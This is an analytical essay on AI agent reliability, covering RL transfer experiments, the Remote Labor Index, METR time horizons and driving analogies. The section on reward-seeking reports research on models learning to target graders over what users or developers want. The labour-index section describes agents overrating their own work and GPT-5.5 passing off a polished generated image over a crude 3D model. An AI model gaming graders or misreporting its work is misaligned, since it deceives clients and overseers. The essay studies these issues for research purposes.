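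Large differences between training and test tasks can prevent transfer. For example, the performance of DreamGym's agents dropped sharply when they moved from websites to household tasks. Researchers could test whether more variety in training would have prevented the drop by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of rollouts, and then testing all three copies in environments that none of them had used. The studies in the table don't isolate variety in this way. Training on SPADE's self-written games worked better than training on a fixed collection of environments, but the games differed from the collection in difficulty and kind as well as in number.

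### Habits as well as skills

Some habits, such as admitting uncertainty or slowing down when something looks wrong, would help in rare situations of every kind. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train such habits directly. They rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and acceptance of correction in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. They then tested the models on more than 50 independent benchmarks, and on most of them the models did better than a baseline that had used the same amount of compute.

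In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with their own data because OpenAI had not published its environments. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 steps, or 51,200 attempts. Its behaviour improved in fields it had not trained on, and asking it to play a harmful character became less effective at making it behave badly. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their machine-written data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

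If the second explanation is right, the same training produces less transfer as models get better, as a pessimist about the long tail would predict. These experiments also measure how a model behaves, not what it can do. An agent that reliably recognizes when it can't do a task can ask for help, which makes failure less harmful, but someone still has to finish the task.

### How training selects a strategy

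A theory borrowed from evolutionary biology offers a partial account of why some things transfer. RL makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so a habit that appears more often in those attempts spreads, much as a gene spreads when its carriers have more offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait:

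ΔT = Cov(w, T) + E(wδ)

In RL, T is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and w is the factor by which the update multiplies that attempt's probability, scaled to average 1. The first term, selection, is positive if attempts with the trait gain probability. The second term covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one generation to the next, and δ is the size of that change.

In the bug-fixing example, two of eight patches pass, so GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If the agent ran the tests before editing in both passing attempts and one failing attempt, the average advantage of those three is +0.96, so running the tests first becomes more common. If the agent also wrote a cheerful closing remark in the same three attempts, that becomes more common too, although it did nothing to fix the bug. A simulation kept the reward the same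 and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. Traits became more common if they were associated with reward and less common if they were associated with poor results.

Reflection AI used a similar rule to predict the results of its own training. Under this rule, how much a behaviour grows depends on how common it already is and on its average advantage. The company fitted a single constant to one run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual rises was 0.79. The rule also implies that the reward stops rising once the model reliably does as well as it previously could in the best of several attempts. Training can therefore spread a useful habit to new situations only if the model already shows that habit sometimes.

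### Why variety favours general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory can run at most 1,000 updates. In each environment, the agent can use a local trick, such as remembering where one program keeps its cargo codes, or a general strategy, such as reading error messages and trying again. It uses each in proportion to its weight, and the general strategy starts with a tenth of the trick's weight. An update raises the natural logarithm of the trick's weight by 0.01 and that of the general strategy's weight by 0.004.

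If the laboratory spends all 1,000 updates in one environment, the logarithm of the trick's frequency rises by 10 and the general strategy's by 4, so the trick ends up about 4,000 times as common. With ten environments and 100 updates in each, each local trick gains only 1 because it is useless in the other environments. The general strategy still gains 4 because every update gives it some practice, and it ends up twice as common as the local trick in each environment. With 100 environments, it is five times as common. The total number of updates is the same, but the agent now relies on a strategy it can also use in the next program.

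The result depends on how well the general strategy transfers between environments. Adding variety makes a strategy more competitive only if it already transfers. If an update in one environment raised the general strategy's weight only a quarter as much in the others, the local tricks would stay ahead in this example however many environments the laboratory used.

### Seeking reward as a general strategy

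Reward-seeking means working out how the grader will score an attempt and aiming for that, a strategy that could work almost everywhere in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may reinforce a widely applicable pattern of thought in more circumstances than a narrow one.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, turns the argument into a simple mathematical model. Each attempt either includes reasoning about the reward or does not, and each approach has its own skill level. If attempts with such reasoning score higher, the reasoning becomes more common. Each approach improves in proportion to how often it is used, so a local habit that starts ahead can stay ahead by getting most of the practice. But practice in one environment also helps in others. If skill at seeking reward transfers better than the local habits do, each added environment speeds up the learning of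 reward-seeking more than the learning of those habits.

With enough environments, reward-seeking can therefore take over even if it was very rare at first. The number of environments required grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity. Training in the essay runs until nothing changes, so adding environments also adds practice, unlike in the fixed budget above. In the essay's more realistic simulations, the result required reward-seeking to improve scores on average and carry over at least as well as the local skills. Those conditions are assumptions, and a commenter suggested that drives tied to one context may be easier to learn because they point more directly to what works there. Another commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't a form of reward-seeking.

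Training on varied tasks can teach an agent to read carefully, check its work and guess what the grader will reward, because all three habits raise its score. Only the first two are sure to help a customer. Held-out benchmarks also have graders, so an agent that has become better at guessing what graders reward will score higher on them and seem more capable. This matters for the long tail because the gain may disappear when the agent does a rare job that nobody grades.

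The evidence that RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run and used made-up documents to teach each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more in line with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. Neither experiment varied the number of environments, so the central prediction about variety still needs a direct test.

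### Changing the rules as well as the tasks

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents become general by practising under different rules. It defines an environment as a set of executable rules that determine which actions the agent can take, how each action changes the world, what the agent can observe, and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a test of success, but leaves the rules alone. A laboratory can therefore add a thousand tasks without adding much variety to the rules its agents practise under.

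In the customs example, a thousand new shipments would be a thousand new tasks in the same environment. The environment changes if saving a form now locks it, or if the program rejects a bad entry without an error message. An agent trained under one set of rules can succeed with fixed habits, but if the rules keep changing, it has to experiment, infer how the current program works and adjust. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more attempts and more tasks mainly strengthen an agent within one set of rules, and that only new rules train it to adapt.

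This fits the invented example with 1,000 updates. Remembering where the cargo codes are works for every form in the same program, so adding forms gives the general strategy no advantage. The measured results also fit. The search agent did well on six new question sets under unchanged rules, while agents that moved from websites to household tasks did badly. This is weak support, however, because household tasks differ from websites in subject as well as in rules. *Scalable Environments* is a position paper and relies mainly on argument.

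It also proposes a way to measure how different two environments are. Let an agent follow some policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, for H steps in environment E and again in E′. The distance is the largest difference that any allowed policy can produce between the two records of observations, actions and feedback:

d(E, E′) = sup D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

Here z is the record, P is the probability of each possible record, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and sup is the largest value over all allowed policies. If the distance is zero, the agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so the second adds no variety. The distance is a useful check on machine-built environments, which can behave identically even if their code is entirely different.

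The measure is less helpful above zero. Suppose two online shops are identical except for one sentence on a help page. A policy that opens the help page reveals the difference, so many standard choices of D would give the two shops the maximum distance, the same score as a shop and a flight simulator. A developer would have to restrict the policies to ones that resemble real use, or directly measure how much worse an agent trained in one environment does in the other.

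If rules matter more than tasks, laboratories should spend more of their budgets on website copies and less on tasks. With $800,000, a laboratory could buy one website copy at $20,000 and 780 tasks at $1,000 each, or 20 copies and 400 tasks. The second purchase would be better, even though it includes about half as many tasks. Laboratories would also have reason to be cautious about the largest collections of environments. The 45,320 environments in daVinci-Env contain many different files and bugs, but the commands an agent uses to read, edit and test code work in much the same way in all of them.

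### How much transfer would hold the cost of a nine steady

The first section showed that if each fix removes 1% of the remaining failures, a nine takes 229 fixes, however heavy the tail. Other constant percentages work in the same way. If each new environment removes a share f of the failures that remain, the number of environments per nine is

N = 1 / −log₁₀(1 − f)

If each environment cut the remaining failure rate by 0.1% through transfer, each additional nine of reliability would take about 2,300 environments. Without transfer, a developer facing the i^-2 tail would need about 55,000 fixes to go from 99.99% to 99.999%, and ten times as many for the next nine. Transfer that seems negligible in an experiment could therefore save most of the later work, provided it does not shrink as more environments are added.

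If Microsoft's twelve applications contributed equally, each removed roughly 1.3% of the remaining failures on one live-website benchmark and 0.4% on the other. At those rates, cutting failures tenfold would take about 170 applications on the first benchmark and 550 on the second. A large laboratory could build that many, but the next few hundred would probably help less, because the first twelve already imitate some of the most common products, such as email and banking. Most of the gain also came from imitating a stronger model, which helps less as the agent approaches that model's level.

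Yin and colleagues provide some evidence that transfer shrinks as training prompts are added. They trained models on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts and tested each on mathematics. Training on the first 1,000 prompts removed 17% of the base model's failures. At that rate, each further 2,000 would have removed 31% of the remaining failures, but the next 2,000 removed 9% and the last 2,000 removed 3%. On programming problems, the prompts after the first 1,000 removed no more failures. Conversation scores kept improving, by 12 points with the second batch and 15 with the third.

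Transfer seems most likely to stop improving when training draws on a fixed set of similar prompts, and new environments might make it improve again. Researchers could check this by plotting the failure rate in unseen environments, on a logarithmic scale, against the number of training environments. A straight downward line would mean that each tenfold reduction in failures, such as going from 90% to 99% success, takes the same number of additional environments, while a flattening line would mean that each reduction takes more than the last.

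Falling prices can make up for some flattening. If the share of failures that each environment removes halves from one nine to the next, the developer needs about twice as many environments, and the total cost stays the same if each is half as expensive. If the price falls fivefold per nine, keeping the total cost the same requires each environment to cover twice as many kinds of situation as it did during the previous nine with the i^-2 tail, and 20 times as many with the i^-1.5 tail.

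The measurements so far cover success rates only up to about 90%, which was the highest programming score after training in these experiments. The search agent still failed on roughly two-thirds of questions or more. The disagreement about long tails is mostly about success rates above 99%, where transfer is much harder to measure. An agent with a 99% success rate fails about ten tasks in a test of 1,000, so training that removed a tenth of those failures would change the result of one task.

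## Agents on paid freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a wide mix of 240 real projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay, and counts how often a client would accept the result. This can show whether agents are improving on the long tail, whatever training they have had, whereas transfer experiments test one kind of training at a time. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%.

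### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the index with Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They started from the 64 job categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped those that would be hard to test, such as local photography, which requires a person on the spot, and work on a website's search ranking, which takes a long time to show results. They hired 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work, and took a few dozen more projects from other sources, partly to include rarer kinds of digital work. After they checked the projects, the index covered 23 of the Upwork categories. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

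The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from mid-2026, describes several projects. In one, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of its current emerald-cut one. The agent receives a photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a new 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. In another, a client wants to redesign a bathroom. The agent receives a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and has to return a clean plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic images of the new room.

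Agents work from the brief and files that the professional supplied, plus a list of file formats the judges can open. Three people compare the result with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that detailed rubrics were often not enough, because a design, like the lawyer's memo in the earlier example, could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards.

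The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence that they can recognise good work, because they rejected nearly everything. Judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree just as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex, so the 2026 scores may depend more on who judged the work.

Many of the early failures were crude mistakes in ordinary parts of the job. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In some sets of images, a house's appearance changed from one view to the next. Some of the later rise could therefore have come from fixing a few common faults.

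### The rise in 2026

The table combines the original results, the Center's update, and the scores in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest model.

| Agent or model | Projects accepted | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | By mid-2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Mid-2026 | Center for AI Safety |
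| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Mid-2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Mid-2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 | Anthropic |

With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about six points either way. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are about one project apart, but Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance.

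The rise is very fast in percentage points, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, which is about a fifth of a nine. The arithmetic in the first section showed that a system facing a heavy tail can reach 90% quickly and then slow down sharply, so we can't tell from a rise to 41% which kind of tail freelance work has. The rise does rule out the idea that agents were stuck near zero on varied work until somebody had dealt with every kind of project separately.

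More than half of the rise came between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Better visual and spatial skills may partly explain this, since many of the index's projects involve 3D models, videos and designs. In the same table, Fable 5.2 scored much higher than its predecessor at controlling simulated robots (65%, up from 28%) and reading charts (73%, up from 45%), but only slightly higher on a rubric-graded test of office work (66%, up from 62%). These skills can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-6 Astra reads charts nearly as well as Fable 5.2 but completes half as many projects.

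### Which kinds of project agents can do

An agent's average score can rise while its success rate on the hardest kinds of work stays near zero. If the 23 categories were equally large, an agent could score 41.3% by succeeding on 95% of the projects in ten categories and none in the other thirteen. Anthropic's table gives only the overall score, so it doesn't show how close Fable 5.2 is to this pattern.

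Descriptions of earlier models do show that success varied by type of work. In 2025 agents succeeded mainly at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. They had more trouble with architecture, games and web development, where finding mistakes requires inspecting the result closely or trying it out. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as tasks agents could not do. It also judged that Fable 5's ring and bathroom were much better than earlier attempts but not good enough to accept as finished work.

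Manus successfully completed six projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 in total, so none of them was among the largest projects, some of which cost more than $10,000. They averaged about $290 each, which is above the median price for all projects but less than half the mean.

Agents can do much worse in particular professions than they do on average. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark tests them on 50 tax assignments, with files on individuals, partnerships and estates, in which they must notice issues the client has overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. Opus 5.5 passes 9.2%, less than half its score on the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%, less than a quarter of its score. The standard is strict, since an attempt has to earn 95% of the rubric to pass. Surge AI also sells training data, so it benefits when models appear to need more.

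*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found progress more evenly spread. It collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 job tasks. The paper describes a "rising tide" of broad, continuous improvement, which is what widespread transfer would produce. It found little sign of ability jumping in some groups of tasks while staying flat in others, as it would if agents mastered one narrow group at a time. However, the study included only tasks that a language model can handle as text, which rules out the ring and the bathroom, so it can't show whether AI is also improving this way at visual work.

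The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that agents could take over whole professions. That may be one reason why Fable 5.2 can do two-fifths of the freelance projects and still fall short of the standard Hong applied to an employee at Epoch AI. A freelancer in the index starts with a written brief and all the necessary files, while an employee often has to work out what the task is.

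### What the rise cannot separate

Better tools explain some of the increase. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful processor when needed. It also added a second agent as a critic to open the files, check them against the brief and send the work back for changes. The Center found that the critic improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It reported results with the new set-up only for the three newer models. Running an older model, such as Opus 4.6, with the same tools and critic would show how much of the increase came from the models themselves.

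In the new set-up, Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, so the model clearly matters too. But the comparison isn't perfectly even, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the others. It got the larger budget because its tokens cost more and the smaller one would have run out before it finished.

Laboratories may also have trained on similar work. The index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which makes it hard for a model to memorise the answers, but a laboratory can buy other logos, floor plans and videos from the same market. A test of office work suggests that this kind of targeting can happen. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has public tasks, and Mercor wrote new ones to extend it. Five models scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks and 58% to 65% on the new ones. Harder questions could explain the drop, but the order changed as well.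 Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the new ones. One plausible reason is that the other models had practised more on work resembling the public set. (Mercor sells such practice, so it has an interest in the result.)

Transfer is the part of the improvement that tools, budgets, base models and targeted training don't explain, and it can't be calculated from the published scores. A laboratory could estimate it by listing the categories it had trained on and reporting scores for the others separately. If Anthropic had built environments only for web development, and Fable 5.2 improved as much at jewellery design as at web development, that would be strong evidence of transfer.

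The index also shows that grading would cost more than buying the projects if a laboratory trained on such work. Freelancers sold their samples for an average of $41. Only 207 of the 550 they supplied passed the checks, so each usable project cost about $109, not counting the researchers' time. A judge needs about 11 minutes per attempt, so judging 64 attempts once each would take about 12 hours. At an illustrative $50 an hour, that is about $600 each time a laboratory uses one training task.

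An AI judge would be far cheaper, but the one the Center built accepted newer models' work much too often. The Center had adjusted it until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. People had therefore rejected at least about 65% of the GPT-5.5 work it approved. A developer who used this judge as the reward would mostly have rewarded bad work.

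GPT-5.5's bathroom shows what a weak judge can miss. The picture looked good because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the same skill with professional software that the agents doing the projects lack. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

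### Slips, and what they do to a long job

A score for whole projects doesn't show whether an agent fails because it lacks a skill or because it makes one careless mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for careless mistakes with 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. Each question belongs to a family of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

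Chance alone would produce most of that drop. If each answer has a 96% to 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, all four answers will be right 85% to 92% of the time. The five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they did not completely lack any of these abilities.

Mistakes of this sort can be fairly easy to reduce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three attempts makes it right about 99.7% of the time. That cuts errors more than tenfold for three times the computing and no new training. The method would help less where the model keeps making the same mistake. This is probably true of visual questions, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, because extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text.

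The exam probably makes the models look less reliable on easy questions than they usually are, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had missed at least once in four tries. Even so, an error rate of 2% would be serious for an agent, whose job may have dozens of steps.

The first section gave the example of a 50-step job with no chance to recover from a mistake. An agent that got 99.9% of steps right finished about 95% of its jobs, but one that gets 98% right finishes only 36% (0.98^50). If the second agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.8%, and it finishes 90% of its jobs. The critic in the Center's tests was an attempt to catch and repair errors in this way.

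On the same assumptions, the rise in the Remote Labor Index requires only a modest improvement in how often agents get each step right. If every project had 50 steps, an agent that completed 2.5% of projects would get 92.9% of steps right, and one that completed 41.3% would get 98.2% right. The error rate per step would have fallen about fourfold. From there, completing 90% of projects would take another eightfold cut, and completing 99% would take a cut of nearly ninetyfold.

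Real failures don't follow this model closely. If most of them came from random slips, longer projects would fail more often, but the Center found that success on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's hours increased. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, contains similar evidence on software. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs per task would have all had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

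An agent that always fails the same third of its tasks cannot score above 67%, no matter how many times it retries. To score higher, it needs new skills, gained by training on those tasks or by transfer from other tasks. Careless mistakes on easy questions and consistent failure on certain projects therefore need different remedies, even when they produce the same average score.

### Driving and software on METR's scale

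METR measures agents' progress by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent fails half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated it for several kinds of work and for Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
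| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Based on distance between takeovers | About 20 months |

Driving improved much more slowly than software on this scale. If mistakes again occur at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the time horizon, so gaining a nine, which is a tenfold cut in the rate, takes about 3.3 doublings. Tesla's system would gain a nine every five and a half years, which is slower than Karpathy's estimate for his time at the company. A software agent whose time horizon doubled every four months would gain one in about 13 months.

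But the two measures are not closely comparable. For software, METR tested agents on tasks of different lengths. For driving, it used a website's figures for the average distance between disengagements, based on reports from Tesla owners, and converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. Owners may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work, and they differ in how quickly they take over. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but left out the company, which does not publish the necessary figures. The 20-month figure therefore describes only Tesla's supervised system, and the industry's best system may have improved at a different rate.

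A deeper mismatch is that task length means different things for software and driving. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them and solve each separately. A two-hour software task is longer than a one-hour task partly because it is harder, whereas a two-hour drive is mostly more of the same driving, with more chances for something to go wrong. The driving figure is therefore close to a measure of how rarely the system makes mistakes, while the software figure also measures how difficult a problem the agent can solve. Agents could quickly learn to solve harder software problems while becoming reliable only slowly, as the results of *Humanity's First Exam* would suggest.

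METR warned in 2025 that it had little data on domains where agents could manage only very short tasks, so it did not know whether agents would catch up or stagnate there. The Remote Labor Index has since provided an example of catching up, though it doesn't fit METR's task-length scale, because its longer projects are not harder for agents. METR also expected real work to be harder than benchmarks, because benchmarks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes it easier for laboratories to train on similar tasks.

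METR has updated the software measurements on its time horizons page up to May 2026, but it still relies on the July 2025 study for other kinds of work. By May, the best models had also become too capable for the software tests to measure well, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Neither study measures how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, which would be much closer to what driverless cars need. METR explains that measuring this would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble those it measured at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other. Anyone who expects a heavy tail would dispute this, because the tail would have its greatest effect above 80%.

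## Where driving and computer work are alike and where they differ

People compared agents with driverless cars well before METR put both on one scale. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he kept his optimism in check by thinking about his Tesla. The car seemed to do everything but clearly needed to become much more reliable, and he thought language models might be in a similar position. When Patel asked what could make such models an economic disappointment, Sutskever named reliability again, because people would have to double-check the answers. He thought such a disappointment was unlikely.

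Andrej Karpathy wrote an essay in 2024 that used driving as a case study for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any job a person can. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would be about ten years before companies could use agents like employees or interns. He said agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate computers well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems could be solved, and said his estimate came from intuition after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

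Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade seemed "like an eternity". He objected that Karpathy expected progress to continue at about its past rate, even though investment had become huge and AI was already speeding up AI research. Over the following year, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which supports Mowshowitz's view of the pace. But agents on the index receive a complete brief for each task, and their memory of what a colleague told them a month earlier is not tested.

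### The argument from driving

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Driverless cars performed impressively many years before they were reliable enough to carry the public.
2. Most of that delay came from rare situations, which developers had to find and fix a few at a time.
3. Agents face a long tail of rare situations too, and they cope only with what their training has prepared them for.
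4. Agents, like cars, have to be extremely reliable before they are worth much.
5. So general agents will arrive many years after the first impressive demonstrations, with a great deal of work for each gain in reliability.

The record of driverless cars supports the premise about demonstrations but only partly supports the premise about rare situations, since ordinary driving faults, hardware and money also held the companies back. The conclusion could still hold, because even without a heavy tail, agents would be delayed if they had to add many nines of reliability and each was as hard to reach as the last. The conclusion depends much more on whether agents have to learn everything in advance and whether they need to be as reliable as cars.

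Karpathy told Patel that the gap between demonstration and product is large where failure does great harm. He included professional software, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, and excluded "vibe coding", in which people let a model write casual programs. Patel pointed out that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, which would be a very high standard for a coding agent, but that agents produce code constantly and would get through the equivalent of seven years much sooner. A company running a thousand agents around the clock would do so in two and a half days, so a rate of serious errors that sounds tolerable for one worker could mean one every few days for the company.

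### Skills built in and skills learned at work

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that anyone who expects AGI soon faces a dilemma over whether agents can handle only what they have practised. AI companies pay suppliers for environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, Patel argues, this preparation is pointless. If they won't, AGI is not near, because nobody can prepare a model for everything that even one job involves.

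Patel's example comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said image classification is a textbook problem and training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares slides differently, so a model would need a training pipeline for this laboratory's macrophages and then another for its next small task. A person can learn both tasks from a colleague's explanations and some practice.

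Suppose a technician who earns $40 an hour spends two hours a week sorting these cells, which comes to about $4,000 a year. If the pipeline cost $20,000 and replaced all of this work, it would take about five years to pay for itself, and the laboratory might change its staining method before then. The task also exists in only one workplace, unlike the customs forms discussed earlier, which were the same in every firm that used the software.

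Preparing agents for every occupation is affordable compared with preparing them for every workplace. If a company pays $2,000 per task, 1,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations would cost $2 billion, about as much as Mercor's recent annual revenue. Ten tasks for each of five million workplaces would cost $100 billion, and the company would have to buy more whenever the workplaces changed. (The numbers of tasks, occupations and workplaces are invented, but the price per task is not.) The dilemma is therefore strongest for local knowledge, such as how one laboratory's slides look or which manager has to approve a refund.

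Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who compares buying expert data to building expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s for which engineers typed in specialists' rules by hand. AI companies now pay specialists to write out examples of their reasoning and train models to imitate them. Millidge infers that models still lack the core ability to learn that AGI would need, and the effort involved made him expect AGI slightly later. His comparison is right about where the knowledge comes from, but adding rules on one subject to an expert system did not improve its advice on another. Trained models can transfer some skills between tasks. For example, practice with some types of date picker helped Microsoft's agent use others.

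### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is that building in a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals. In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he adds that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even a very inefficient method can be profitable. This weakens another of his December arguments. He had taken AI companies' purchases of office-work environments as a sign that they expected their models to keep generalising poorly, because nobody needs to teach a model slide-making to automate AI research. But a company that expected models to learn on the job within two years would still buy slide-making tasks if they paid for themselves within one year.

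Another reply is that a model may not need to change its weights to learn on the job. It can already learn temporarily from its context window, the text and other material it can take into account at once. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the optimists' argument that people often need six months in a job before they are productive, and that a large enough context window could hold that much experience. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that context and better memory tools can imitate much of what people call continual learning, or learning after a model is released.

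Keeping six months of work in a model's context would take a lot of memory. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to two million words, or about 2.7 million tokens, over the 1,000 working hours in six months. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so it would need over 850 gigabytes to hold them all. Newer designs need less memory per token. Video takes far more tokens, about a million an hour, so a six-month recording of everything on the worker's screen would be nearly 400 times as long as the words.

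It is also unclear how much a model can learn this way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in context probably recombines ideas the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to get models to learn by changing their weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever now agrees with Patel that the lack of this ability is a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems. For Sutskever, this obstacle is separate from the one he named in 2023, since a system can be reliable at everything it was taught and still be unable to learn a new job.

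An unnamed commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that a whole company of agents, rather than a single one, could study its agents' failures, talk to customers, decide which skill was missing, build environments for it and train the next model. Even if the agents needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies could collect it in a tenth of the time a person would take. The commenter added that this would not work for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The same limit applies to more ordinary work, such as reading the biologist's slides. Ten thousand agents in other laboratories would learn a lot about macrophages in general but would not see this biologist's slides.

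The commenter also thought that agents without continual learning could speed up the research needed to achieve it, shortening the work from perhaps 5 to 15 years to between one and three. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover how to build it. The experiments described earlier offer some support for both views. Agents beat researchers' ideas for fixing faults in small models when a benchmark could score each attempt, but they were poor at judging which research proposals were good. Their usefulness for research on continual learning therefore depends partly on whether people can devise a quick and trustworthy test of how well a system learns on the job.

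Patel's later essay largely resolves his own dilemma. He now says that training in environments makes an agent competent enough to start learning from real work. On that view, the training has a purpose even if learning on the job arrives soon. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the company would train the underlying model to match, without the week's context, the predictions the agent made with it. This needs no environment or rubric for the task, but it relies on the user to recognise good work.

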